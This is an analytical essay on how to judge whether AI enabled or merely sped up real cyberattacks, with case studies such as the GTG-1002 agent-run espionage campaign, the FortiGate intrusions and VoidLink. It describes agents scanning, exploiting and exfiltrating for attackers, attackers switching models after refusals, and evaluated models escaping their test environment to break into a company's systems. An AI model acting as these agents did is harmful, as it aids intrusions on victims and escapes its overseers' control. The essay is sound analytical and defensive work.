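| Grade | Incidents | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | Telemetry, recovered prompts, or malware that calls a model |
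| Strong | 110 | A credible firm's or agency's inference from code or other traces |
| Suspected | 33 | Thin or second-hand evidence, or the attacker's own claim |

The database ranks an attacker's own claim as weaker evidence than an inference from style. That is sensible for a boast on a forum, but a confession that matches the files on the attacker's laptop is better evidence than a boast or an inference from style.

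The grades measure confidence that the attacker used AI, not how much AI contributed to the attack. For example, a recovered chat about the spelling of a ransom note would be enough for a grade of "confirmed".

The database also classifies incidents by how much of the attack the AI ran. The AI assisted a human in 197 incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two groups together made up none of the 27 incidents in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Some of that growth is probably real, but the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and published, and an attack that an AI ran by itself is more newsworthy than one in which it fixed a script.

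An invented example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose 1,000 AI-assisted attacks take place in a year and AI largely runs 50 of them. If investigators publish reports on half of those 50 and on one in fifty of the other 950, the record will contain 25 attacks largely run by AI and 19 others. AI would have largely run 5% of all the AI-assisted attacks but 57% of the recorded ones.

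Only 57 of the entries were reported by two or more independent publishers, while 201 were reported by one and 31 are known only through an incident database. In 170 cases, nobody has named the model, so an analyst can't ask what would have happened without that particular model.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a group using Claude for espionage in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at "a handful" of them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* notes that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not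 support hacking.

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that divided an attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. After a person entered a target, Claude examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected credentials, moved through the network, extracted data, sorted it by its value to intelligence officers and wrote up the results. The framework used standard open-source tools for much of this work, such as scanning networks and cracking passwords.

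People decided when to move from exploring a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Anthropic's public summary estimates four to six such critical decisions in each campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

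Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. The public summary at first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The full report gives the lower rate, so the mistake may not have affected the estimate, but readers can't check the calculation.

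### Criticism of the report

Many security researchers objected that they couldn't verify Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared such indicators privately with partners. That helps those partners, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account. Press coverage adds little support, because the many articles about the campaign listed in the AI Incident Database all draw on Anthropic's disclosure.

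Others doubted that the attackers could have got so much help from Claude. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". But the logs that OALABS and Cisco Talos studied in 2026 show even unskilled attackers getting extensive help from commercial models. These logs came from the attackers' own files, not from a provider. They don't confirm the details of GTG-1002, but they make Anthropic's account more plausible.

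Sceptics also argued at the time that AI agents couldn't complete long tasks without human input and did little more than hacking tools that had existed for decades. The first claim no longer holds. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment, linked several real vulnerabilities together and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, as Cisco Talos recounts. The agents' new abilities don't settle the second claim, which is about whether AI provided uplift over older tools in the GTG-1002 case. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

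### Why the share of work isn't uplift

The figure of 80 to 90% depends on which work we count. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. Suppose, with invented figures, that they spent 300 hours building it and then ran 30 campaigns that each took ten hours of work, nine of them done by Claude. Claude would have done 90% of the work in the campaigns but only 45% of all the work, or 270 of 600 hours.

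Even an exact figure for the AI's share of the work wouldn't show how much the group needed Claude. Scanning a network and sorting many stolen documents both count towards that share. Without Claude, an operator could have started the same scanner in a few minutes, but sorting the documents might have taken analysts weeks.

The closest Anthropic comes to saying what would have happened without AI is Klein's estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. A state-backed group can probably find ten people, which suggests that AI sped up at least some of the intrusions. It may have enabled others if those people would have been busy elsewhere.

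AI may have added a lot to an attack even if people could have done each task by hand. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found that GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated medium-risk. They argue that GTG-1002 stood out because its AI agent linked the steps and made decisions as it went. An operator who could do any one of the tasks by hand might still be unable to do all of them against several organisations at once.

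In another case, AI did much of the hacking but apparently contributed nothing to the thefts. A Chinese hacker used the DeepSeek model to run attacks autonomously, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). Those attacks failed because they couldn't get past the targets' authentication, and he carried out the thefts manually with conventional methods. If the summary is right, an analyst who measured only how much of the hacking he delegated would have wrongly credited AI with the thefts.

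### Errors to check for

A provider can measure the AI's share only of the work it can see. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see GTG-1002's activity outside Claude. It also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to the victims' networks. The 80 to 90% figure for the AI's share leaves out whatever those teams did by hand or with other tools.

Sometimes no single party knows everything the AI did. In May 2026, researchers linked a large number of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public library of software, to OpenAI agents. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed that its platform had been involved but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems couldn't confirm that AI had written the packages. An analyst should record what each party confirmed rather than label the whole account "confirmed".

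Attackers also switch models. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude fell short, and Cisco Talos saw another attacker switch to an unrestricted model after the first one refused him. If one provider's records end with a refusal, the attacker may have given up, continued by hand or moved to a different chatbot, and each possibility implies a different counterfactual.

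The people who publish these findings often have a stake in them. Huntress ends its analysis by recommending its own monitoring product. Anthropic sells the model that GTG-1002 used, and it argued in its report on the attack that defenders need such models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. He had an interest too, because Meta released open-weight models.

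Claims that run against the publisher's interest deserve more weight, though a stake in a finding doesn't make it false. Huntress had a strong commercial reason to present the PowerShell script as a breakthrough for attackers, so its remark that AI hadn't changed the game is more persuasive than its general warnings about AI-written malware. Similarly, Klein's admission that people did the hardest part of the GTG-1002 operation is better evidence than Anthropic's headline about an AI-orchestrated campaign.

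## Judging what the attacker could do without AI

Once the analyst knows what the AI did, she can ask whether the attacker could have done it without AI. The less able the attacker, the more likely that AI enabled the attack. The freight company's novice needed the chatbot, but the expert had already carried out a dozen robberies and could have managed without it.

An attacker's ability has to be judged against the task. Even a novice can type in a password he has bought, so AI didn't enable that step for him. Whether AI enabled the attack as a whole depends on whether he could have managed the hardest step without it.

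Investigators usually infer an attacker's skill from the attack, taking well-made tools and smooth movement through the network as signs of a skilled attacker. When AI makes the tools and plans the route, their quality depends on the model as well as the attacker. This leads to a systematic error, because an attacker who got more help from AI looks more skilled and so seems to have needed that help less.

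Suppose that 100 experts and 1,000 novices each attack one company. Without AI, 60 of the experts and 10 of the novices would succeed, so an analyst who attributed every success to an expert would be right 60 times in 70. With AI, 80 experts and 240 novices succeed, and the same rule is right only 80 times in 320. If AI never hinders anyone, it was necessary for 250 of the 320 successes, or 78%. But an analyst who still followed the old rule would credit all 320 to experts and conclude that AI had mostly saved them time. (All these figures are invented.)

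### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues looked at skill across 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, summarised what each had done and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave them 13,873 observed actions.

They also scored each account from 0 to 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which sums ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The attacker's technical skill is one component of the score.

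Skill made surprisingly little difference. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining components was only r = 0.28, so differences in assessed skill account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

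Guru and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker's skill only weakly predicts how much uplift a model gives them. If they are right, low skill is poor evidence that AI enabled an attack. But ARiES doesn't estimate what the attacker would have done without Claude, so it doesn't measure uplift in the sense of how much difference the AI made.

The score is meant to show which cases most deserve defenders' attention. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. ARiES adds its components so that a case still gets a score when one is missing. For example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread by itself. A formula that multiplied by intent would give this case a zero because the user meant no harm, but defenders would still want to know about him.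 Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, because the components are added, the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Suppose the freight company's novice and expert had given a model the same work. The model's contribution and the attack's impact would be the same in both cases, and the expert's greater skill would, if anything, give her the higher score. But only the novice couldn't have carried out the attack alone. A high score is a good reason to investigate an account, but it isn't evidence that AI enabled the attack.

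The weak correlation may also partly reflect how Anthropic gathered the data. It scored attackers largely on what they did with its models, so it may have overrated the skill of a novice who wrote good malware with Claude's help. Such errors would make any real relationship between skill and the rest of the score look weaker. The selection of accounts could also distort the correlation. A beginner who asked two questions and gave up probably left too little detail to qualify, as did an expert who wanted help with one small program.

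The technique counts have a similar weakness, because they cover only what people used Claude for. If a skilled attacker used Claude for 20 techniques and another 15 (an invented number) without it, he would look only slightly more versatile than a novice who used Claude for all 16 of his. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago, but give no count from that time.

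The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the study's first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more attackers of low and middling skill use models for live operations, whereas earlier such attackers had mostly asked for help with preparation. This shift is evidence that AI is extending what less skilled people attempt.

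We can't tell from the score how many attacks AI enabled, because the score includes the model's contribution. Attackers who hand more work to a better model can score higher even if they could have done all of it themselves.

### What sophistication no longer shows

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that for decades, investigators attributed sophisticated operations to state-sponsored hackers and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that this inference is no longer reliable. The claim is about who the attacker is, but it also undermines judgements of skill, because the quality of an operation no longer shows what the attacker could do without AI.

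Anthropic's hand-picked cases show that the old practice of inferring an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack can fail, but not how often it does. AI can easily make a weak attacker's work look strong, so good work is weak evidence of skill. Clumsy work is better evidence of a lack of skill, because an attacker whose work stays clumsy despite a lot of help from AI is probably weak, or at least wasn't trying very hard.

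### Evidence that AI didn't shape

Better evidence of skill comes from what the attacker did without AI. The best is an earlier attack of the same kind, from before he had access to a capable model. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies may have such a record. It had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms, and in one of those intrusions it took about 26 gigabytes of data, for which it sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. Anthropic doesn't date the earlier attacks or say whether the group used AI in them. If it did, they show only what it could do with older models.

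An attacker's training and employment are less direct evidence. In Anthropic's espionage case, one of the two Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. That doesn't show that he could have found flaws in security products without Claude at the rate his group did with it.

Mistakes can also show how much an attacker understands without AI, especially in parts of the job where he didn't think to ask it for help. One French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys. He also exposed the address of one of his own servers and the access codes for his messaging bots. The system looks like the work of a capable engineer, but these mistakes suggest he didn't fully understand what he was running.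 They are weak evidence, because skilled people also get careless, and a model may have written the code that exposed him.

If the analyst has the attacker's prompts, the questions in them show the limits of his knowledge. An expert might specify a program and the language to write it in, while a novice might paste in an error message and ask what it means. The most useful questions are about things that anyone able to do the work alone would have to know. A request for code is weak evidence that the attacker couldn't write it himself, since experts also request code to save typing.

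### What the attacker does when the model fails

The most useful evidence in the record is what the attacker does after the AI fails at a task or refuses to help. In a real incident, this is the closest we can get to seeing him work without AI.

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The devices were reachable from the internet and had weak passwords with no second login check. As far as Amazon could see, the attacker didn't exploit any flaw in the FortiGate software.

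Amazon could study the attacker's methods because the attacker had left attack plans, source code and victim details unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. AI had written much of this material. Amazon rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium, although the number and variety of the custom tools would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

The attacker's failures are the best evidence for that rating. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a victim's network differed from the plan. They couldn't compile custom exploits, work out why an attempt had failed or find another way in. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures against services the victims had already repaired, and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". When a network proved difficult, they moved on to an easier one.

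This evidence has limits. Models tend to fail on the hardest tasks, so an attacker who can't do those alone might still manage easier ones. AWS says this attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine work. Moving on to another target is also a weak sign of incompetence, since even an expert might abandon a difficult device with 600 to choose from. The attacker also tried to repair exploits and couldn't, which is stronger evidence of incompetence.

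AI's effect on this campaign therefore depends on which outcome we ask about. Someone who can run standard tools could probably have got into some devices with weak passwords without AI, so AI may only have saved time on those break-ins. AI more plausibly enabled the campaign as a whole, which Amazon thinks would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The hardest outcome to judge is the theft of complete password databases from several organisations. The attacker used well-known tools for this, but may not have known how to combine them without the AI's instructions.

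TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* leaves out these distinctions by calling the attacker a novice. AI probably enabled nearly everything if that is true, but it may have enabled much less if the attacker had low-to-medium skill, as Amazon says.

A refusal can be more informative than a failure, because models sometimes refuse tasks they could easily do. If the attacker then does the task by hand, he didn't need AI for it. If he gives up and has no other model to use, he probably needed it. But attackers often do have another model. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial services and went to the second for help with moving further into a network. Switching models after a refusal shows that an attacker wanted AI's help, but not whether he could have managed without it.

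### The Japanese teenagers

Several Japanese cases show how much the verdict can depend on who describes the attacker. In January 2025, attackers took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. That December, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old boy from Osaka. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that, according to the police, he took the records with a program he had made with ChatGPT. He had started learning programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition.

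A second-year high school student in Japan would normally have left elementary school in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So the boy had started programming without its help. That doesn't prove he could have written this program alone, but it raises the serious possibility that AI only sped up his work.

Two other accounts conflict with Jiji Press's report of the boy's record. Rankiteo's *Rakuten Mobile*, a blog post about AI-assisted attacks, claims that the boy had no technical background. Asia Today's *초등생 낀 日10대 해킹…생성AI로 만든 프로그램에 724만건 털렸다*, a Korean newspaper article, describes AI as giving attack tools to minors who lacked programming knowledge. Both descriptions suggest that AI enabled the attack.

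A smaller difference in wording also matters. Kyodo's *17-yr-old suspected of carrying out cyberattack with AI help in Japan* (2025), citing an investigative source, describes the program as "generated by" a conversational AI. That suggests the AI did all the programming, whereas saying the boy created it using ChatGPT leaves open the possibility that he wrote most of it himself.

The accounts of the Rakuten Mobile case are just as unclear. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over fraudulent subscriptions to the company's phone service. The Japan Times (2025) reports that police believe the boys obtained at least 2,500 subscriptions, although the arrests concerned only 105. The boys allegedly logged in with other people's IDs and passwords, which they had bought through the messaging app Telegram.

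Unnamed police sources told the newspaper that the 16-year-old had led development of the program that automated the fraud, and that the program "used ChatGPT". This could mean that ChatGPT helped write the program or that the program sent requests to ChatGPT as it ran. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) cites press reports that the boys developed the program using ChatGPT. According to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, which draws on the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, the program was home-made and ChatGPT made the scheme more efficient. If Automaton's version is right, the boys might have been able to commit the same fraud without AI, but more slowly. They could not have done it this way without the stolen passwords.

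A third case includes an unusually direct statement about what the attacker could do without AI. In November 2025, a 15-year-old allegedly cancelled 46,812 accounts at Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he found the weakness himself by analysing the company's data traffic and kept going after the company blocked him. He had been programming since about the fourth grade.

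NDTV's *15-Year-Old Arrested In Japan For Using ChatGPT To Delete 46,000 Anime Accounts* quotes the teenager as saying he wrote the code for the cancellations himself. Because it ran slowly, he asked ChatGPT for help and finished the program in a different programming language. If that is true, he already had a working program, and AI sped up the attack. He might be exaggerating his own part to look clever, but the police could check his claim by looking for the earlier version on his computer.

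These reports describe arrests and allegations, and none gives a court's finding about what ChatGPT contributed. In July 2026, the Kaikatsu boy's case was still before a juvenile court, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. He had admitted the charges of unauthorised access and obstruction of business, but neither charge depends on whether he used AI. For both the Kaikatsu and Rakuten Mobile cases, *AI Hacking Incidents* gives even the claim that the attackers used AI its lowest grade, "suspected".

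### Delegation, bought tools and mixed groups

An expert who delegates to an AI can leave the same traces as a novice. Anthropic describes criminals who give an AI a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen password, and let it work out the details. Often the criminals don't understand the victim's systems. A beginner has to work this way, but an expert may choose to because she has many victims and doesn't want to study each network.

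Vague prompts are weak evidence of low skill. Corrections are better evidence of skill, because an attacker who notices a subtle mistake by the model and explains how to fix it must know something about the work. But an expert who is happy with the results may never need to correct anything, so a lack of corrections doesn't show that the attacker is a novice.

An unskilled attacker didn't necessarily need AI, because he may have been able to buy what he couldn't make. Particle.news' *Tokyo Police Arrest Teen Site Operator and Student*, an aggregator's summary, describes another Rakuten Mobile fraud, in which a 20-year-old student obtained phone lines through a website that a 19-year-old ran for the purpose. The student didn't have to write a program or ask a chatbot to write one. If a similar customer had used a chatbot for some minor part of the fraud, an analyst who looked only at his skill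 might conclude that AI had enabled it, even though the website had done the difficult part.

Ready-made tools complicate the judgement, even when they contain AI. PentAGI, a publicly available framework for hacking with AI agents, provides much of the structure that GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. An attack that runs on it can look well designed even though the attacker designed none of it. The analyst then has to ask whether the attacker could have found a non-AI tool that would have done the same job.

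Groups of mixed skill are harder still to judge, because no single skill level describes them. The 18-year-old arrested in July 2026 over the Kaikatsu attack had taught himself programming from about the third grade and once came third in a cybersecurity competition. He denies part of the allegations. The Osaka boy's program had circulated in a group chat, and the authorities believe others may have taken part, including a child then in the sixth grade. Asia Today, citing Japanese newspapers, reports that police think the group divided the work and suspect a 19-year-old of analysing the stolen data.

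The sixth-grader, if he took part, probably couldn't have written the program, but he didn't need ChatGPT because a friend could supply it. If that friend would have written it without AI a few weeks later, AI only sped up the child's part in the attack too. It is better to judge the group by the most capable member who would have been willing to do the work, because judging it by its youngest or average member would exaggerate how much it needed AI.

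Whether AI enabled an attack depends on what the attacker would have done without it, so his willingness can matter as much as his ability. A good programmer might join an attack because ChatGPT cuts his share of the work from a month to an evening. If he would never have spent a month on it, AI enabled his attack even though he had all the skill he needed.

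## Judging how new the task was

Whether a method is new to the world does not settle whether AI enabled the attack. AI may have enabled an attacker to use a method that security courses have taught for twenty years, if the method was new to him. An attacker may also have done something nobody had seen before without needing AI.

### New to whom

A task is new to the world if nobody has done it before. It is new to a class of attacker if others have done it but nobody in that class has, as when a lone criminal uses a technique that only intelligence services had used. It is new to an individual if he has never done it. The freight company breach was an old kind of crime that the expert had committed a dozen times, so it was new only to the novice.

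If a task was new to the world, the attacker had no ready-made tool or instructions to use in place of AI. Either the attacker or the model could have worked out how to do it. An expert who has studied one brand of firewall for years might discover a new flaw in it herself and ask a model only to tidy up her code. To tell whether she or the model found the flaw, the analyst needs her prompts or a record of her earlier discoveries.

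If an attack is new for a class of attacker, that suggests something had been stopping that class from carrying it out. If the obstacle was a lack of skill and AI supplied the skill, AI probably enabled the attack. But a criminal gang that suddenly works like an intelligence service may have hired someone who used to work for one, or got hold of a leaked tool. The gang may also have had the skill all along and seen no profit in using it.

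Whether the task was new to the attacker bears most directly on the verdict, because "enabled" and "accelerated" are claims about what this attacker would have done without AI. Someone who manages a task for the first time just after he starts using a capable model may well have needed the model, but he may also have been practising for a year. His first known attempt may not be his first, because attackers change names and investigators miss attacks.

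The age of a method can be a poor guide to whether AI enabled an attack. In an invented example, free tools for a method have been available for ten years. Without AI, 90 of 100 experts and 5 of 100 novices can use them successfully. With AI, 95 experts and 60 novices can. If AI never hinders anyone, it was necessary for 5 of the experts' 95 successes (about 5%) and 55 of the novices' 60 (about 92%), even though both groups used the same method.

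### Verizon's count of rare techniques

The largest published attempt to measure novelty is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecommunications company's annual study of security breaches. Anthropic supplied data on 793 threat actors it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026, with their behaviour sorted into ATT&CK techniques. The median actor sought help from AI with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

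To judge whether people in Anthropic's data were using AI for common or rare techniques, Verizon used MITRE's list of known malware and hacking tools, which records the techniques each one uses. Verizon counted how many of these programs used each technique in the data, assuming that a technique with few existing tools is rare in practice. The median was 55 programs. Techniques with one known example or none made up less than 2.5% of the observations. Two that stood out were tampering with the firmware that starts a computer and an obscure way of hiding code inside a running Linux program.

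That 2.5% is a share of 9,897 observations of a technique, not of the 793 actors or of attacks. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* calls it a share of "AI-assisted actions", which readers could easily take to mean attacks. It amounts to about 247 observations of rare techniques. These could have come from as many different actors, almost a third of the total, or from a few specialists, in which case hardly anyone else used a rare technique.

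The 9,897 observations also probably leave out some of what the actors did. 793 actors with a median of 15 techniques each would normally produce about 12,000 observations or more. Verizon calls the 9,897 "AI-assisted malware observations" in its summary, so the count may cover only techniques that malware can carry out.

Verizon points out that "rare" doesn't mean "novel". Anthropic sorted everything into existing ATT&CK entries, so a new method could appear only under the nearest old heading. A newly discovered flaw in a web server, for example, would go under the common technique of exploiting software that faces the internet. Guru and colleagues, whose study of 832 accounts draws on the same source of data, note that ATT&CK also has no entries for an AI agent linking one stage to the next. The low figure is therefore good evidence that attackers mostly ask for help with familiar kinds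 of task, but weak evidence about how often they find something new within those kinds.

The median of 55 known programs also doesn't measure how many alternatives to AI an attacker had. Researchers recovered many of the programs in such catalogues from attacks by intelligence services and criminal groups, which don't share them with beginners. A technique can have dozens of known examples and still be out of reach for someone who can't get or operate any of them.

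Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but Verizon also says that AI helps less sophisticated attackers do what was once beyond them. For those attackers, AI may have enabled an attack rather than only sped it up, even if the attack looks entirely ordinary to its victim.

AI can also help with an old task without making a visible difference. Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. This evidence is limited because phishing's share can stay the same while the number of breaches rises, and the data don't cover fraud against individuals.

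Verizon warned that its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". It drafted part of the report in February 2026, about two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself.

### Old methods in more hands

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes Mythos into account and still agrees with Verizon. According to the essay, Mythos found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and in testing it produced working exploits 72.4% of the time. But Anthropic had given the model only to selected companies, and CSIS saw a wide gap between what AI could do in a laboratory and what attackers were doing with it. It argues that in real attacks, AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and easier to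 use.

The essay cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by adversaries who use AI in 2025 than in 2024. Most of those attacks used existing methods. CSIS also argues that criminals' AI-written malware is often poor. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, had the same encryption flaws because both drew on templates from WormGPT, an AI tool. Skilled developers might have caught the flaws, but less skilled operators often can't.

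CSIS and CrowdStrike expect attackers of middling ability to gain the most. They know enough to check what a model gives them, but previously lacked the people and time to work at large scale. Elite groups gain less because they could already do most of what AI offers, as do beginners, because they can't tell when the model is wrong.

CSIS describes the change as one "in timelines, not in type". This is a fair description of the methods, but it doesn't mean that each attack would still have happened without AI, only later. In the same essay, CSIS says that AI increases the number of people who can carry out such attacks. If a middling group launches an attack that only elite groups could have managed before, AI may have enabled it even though the type of attack is old. Similarly, CSIS calls the person who breached nine Mexican government agencies capable, but thinks his results were well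 beyond what he could have achieved without AI.

CSIS quotes a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. This seems to conflict with Verizon's data on phishing, but both could be right, because a company's other defences may still prevent a breach after someone clicks.

### VoidLink

VoidLink, a framework for attacking Linux systems and especially cloud servers, is among the best-documented cases of advanced malware written mainly by AI. CSIS calls it an outlier. It can hide on a compromised machine and explore the cloud services around it, and it has more than 30 modules for use after a break-in. Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company, at first thought several people had built it over many months.

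Check Point changed its mind after seeing planning documents and source code that the developer had accidentally exposed. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that AI wrote almost all of the framework, probably under one person's direction. According to Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI to build a powerful Linux*, the developer set the goals and constraints, and an AI agent designed the system and divided the work among three virtual teams. The plans allowed 20 to 30 weeks, but VoidLink was working in less than one week and soon exceeded 88,000 lines of code.

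The evidence that AI wrote VoidLink is better than usual. It includes dated files, test results and the developer's own plans, which closely match the code. Techzine reports that Check Point also gave the leaked plans to an AI agent, which generated code from them. This shows that the method works, but not that the developer used it for every part. The full record of his exchanges with the AI is missing, so we can't tell how often he corrected it. SecurityBuzz (2026) reports that another company, Ontinue, independently took apart the finished program. Such an analysis can confirm what VoidLink does, but is little help in judging how much of it a person could have written.

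It is less clear who built VoidLink and whether anyone has attacked a real victim with it. Cisco Talos found a group using it against technology and financial companies, but couldn't rule out that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked as a test. If it was, it wasn't an AI-assisted incident. The Hacker News (2026) also reports that Talos believes several teams shared the development, which conflicts with Check Point's account of a single developer. The AI's division of the work among virtual teams might have made the code look like a group effort, but that is a guess.

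It is also unclear when work on VoidLink began. Check Point places the start of development in late November 2025. But VPN Central's *VoidLink malware framework raises alarms for Kubernetes, cloud, and AI-hosting Linux workloads* reports that Talos traced the group's activity against victims back to September. The group may have used other tools at first, or work on VoidLink may have begun earlier than the leaked files suggest.

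Even on Check Point's account, VoidLink was new mainly in how it was made. Attackers already had malware that hides on Linux machines and takes add-on modules. Check Point was surprised that one person could produce such a polished example so quickly. It had previously linked AI-written malware mainly to inexperienced attackers, or to programs that largely copied the functions of open-source tools.

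Check Point considers the developer capable, so he might have built something similar by hand. The plans allowed 20 to 30 weeks, but an AI wrote them for three teams, so they are a poor guide to how long he would have needed. If each team stood for one full-time programmer, one person would have needed roughly 60 to 90 weeks. By that rough estimate, AI enabled him to have the framework within three months. Over two years, AI only sped up the work, assuming he would have kept going that long without it. An attack that used VoidLink would have to be judged separately, because the attacker might have managed with a different tool.

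VoidLink may also be less unusual than it seems. Check Point notes that capable developers who use AI in a disciplined way leave far fewer traces in open forums. We know how VoidLink was made only because its developer was careless with his files.

### GTG-10007's unknown flaws

GTG-10007 is Anthropic's name for the Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included two undergraduates. It targeted about fifty organisations and had AI agents search security products for flaws around the clock. The agents examined a product's code, suggested possible weaknesses and tested them on copies of the product in the group's laboratory.

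The group's research on one major security product yielded several previously unknown flaws, which the group validated in its laboratory. A separate effort on network appliances, such as the devices that guard a company's connection to the internet, yielded more than a dozen "possible" zero-days (flaws that the product's maker doesn't yet know about) in one month. The group also developed working exploits for several families of appliances.

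A successful laboratory test is decent evidence that a flaw is real, because the exploit has worked on a copy of the product. It is weaker evidence that the flaw is new, since the maker or another researcher may already have found it. Anthropic does not mention any confirmation by the makers of these products, so an analyst should treat the dozen findings as possible discoveries.

It is also unclear whether any of the new flaws helped the group break into a real network. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries, but doesn't report any break-in through a flaw the group had discovered. All the group's hands-on intrusions targeted victims in China. Some followed leads from its automated attacks, while others began with weak or stolen passwords or with control panels left open to the internet. Anthropic also says the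 group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, perhaps through its automated tools, but doesn't say a new flaw made this possible.

Experts found zero-days long before AI could help, so the activity is not new, even if these flaws are real and previously unknown. Whether it was new to this group depends on what its members had found before. A dozen candidates a month would be remarkable for most undergraduates. Anthropic says AI accelerated this kind of research, though it isn't using "accelerated" in the strict sense.

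Anthropic also says that none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. If "technique" means a general method, such as exploiting a software flaw, this is consistent with the group's discoveries and even with a hacktivist's use of a previously undocumented exploit. The statement also covers only what the operations depended on, so it can be true of a group that has zero-days but could get in with a stolen password.

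Anthropic's cases run to August 2026, six months beyond the data it gave Verizon, and they support Verizon's conclusion that attackers mostly use known methods. But both sets of evidence come from Anthropic's observations of its own users, so the cases don't independently confirm that conclusion. They also can't show what attackers would do with a model that finds unknown flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos models do, because Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those models.

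### Tracing the history of a task

To judge how new a task was, an analyst can work through four steps:

1. **Search for earlier public tools and instructions that do the same job.** She should describe the job by what the attacker needed done, neither so broadly that nothing seems new nor so exactly that everything does.
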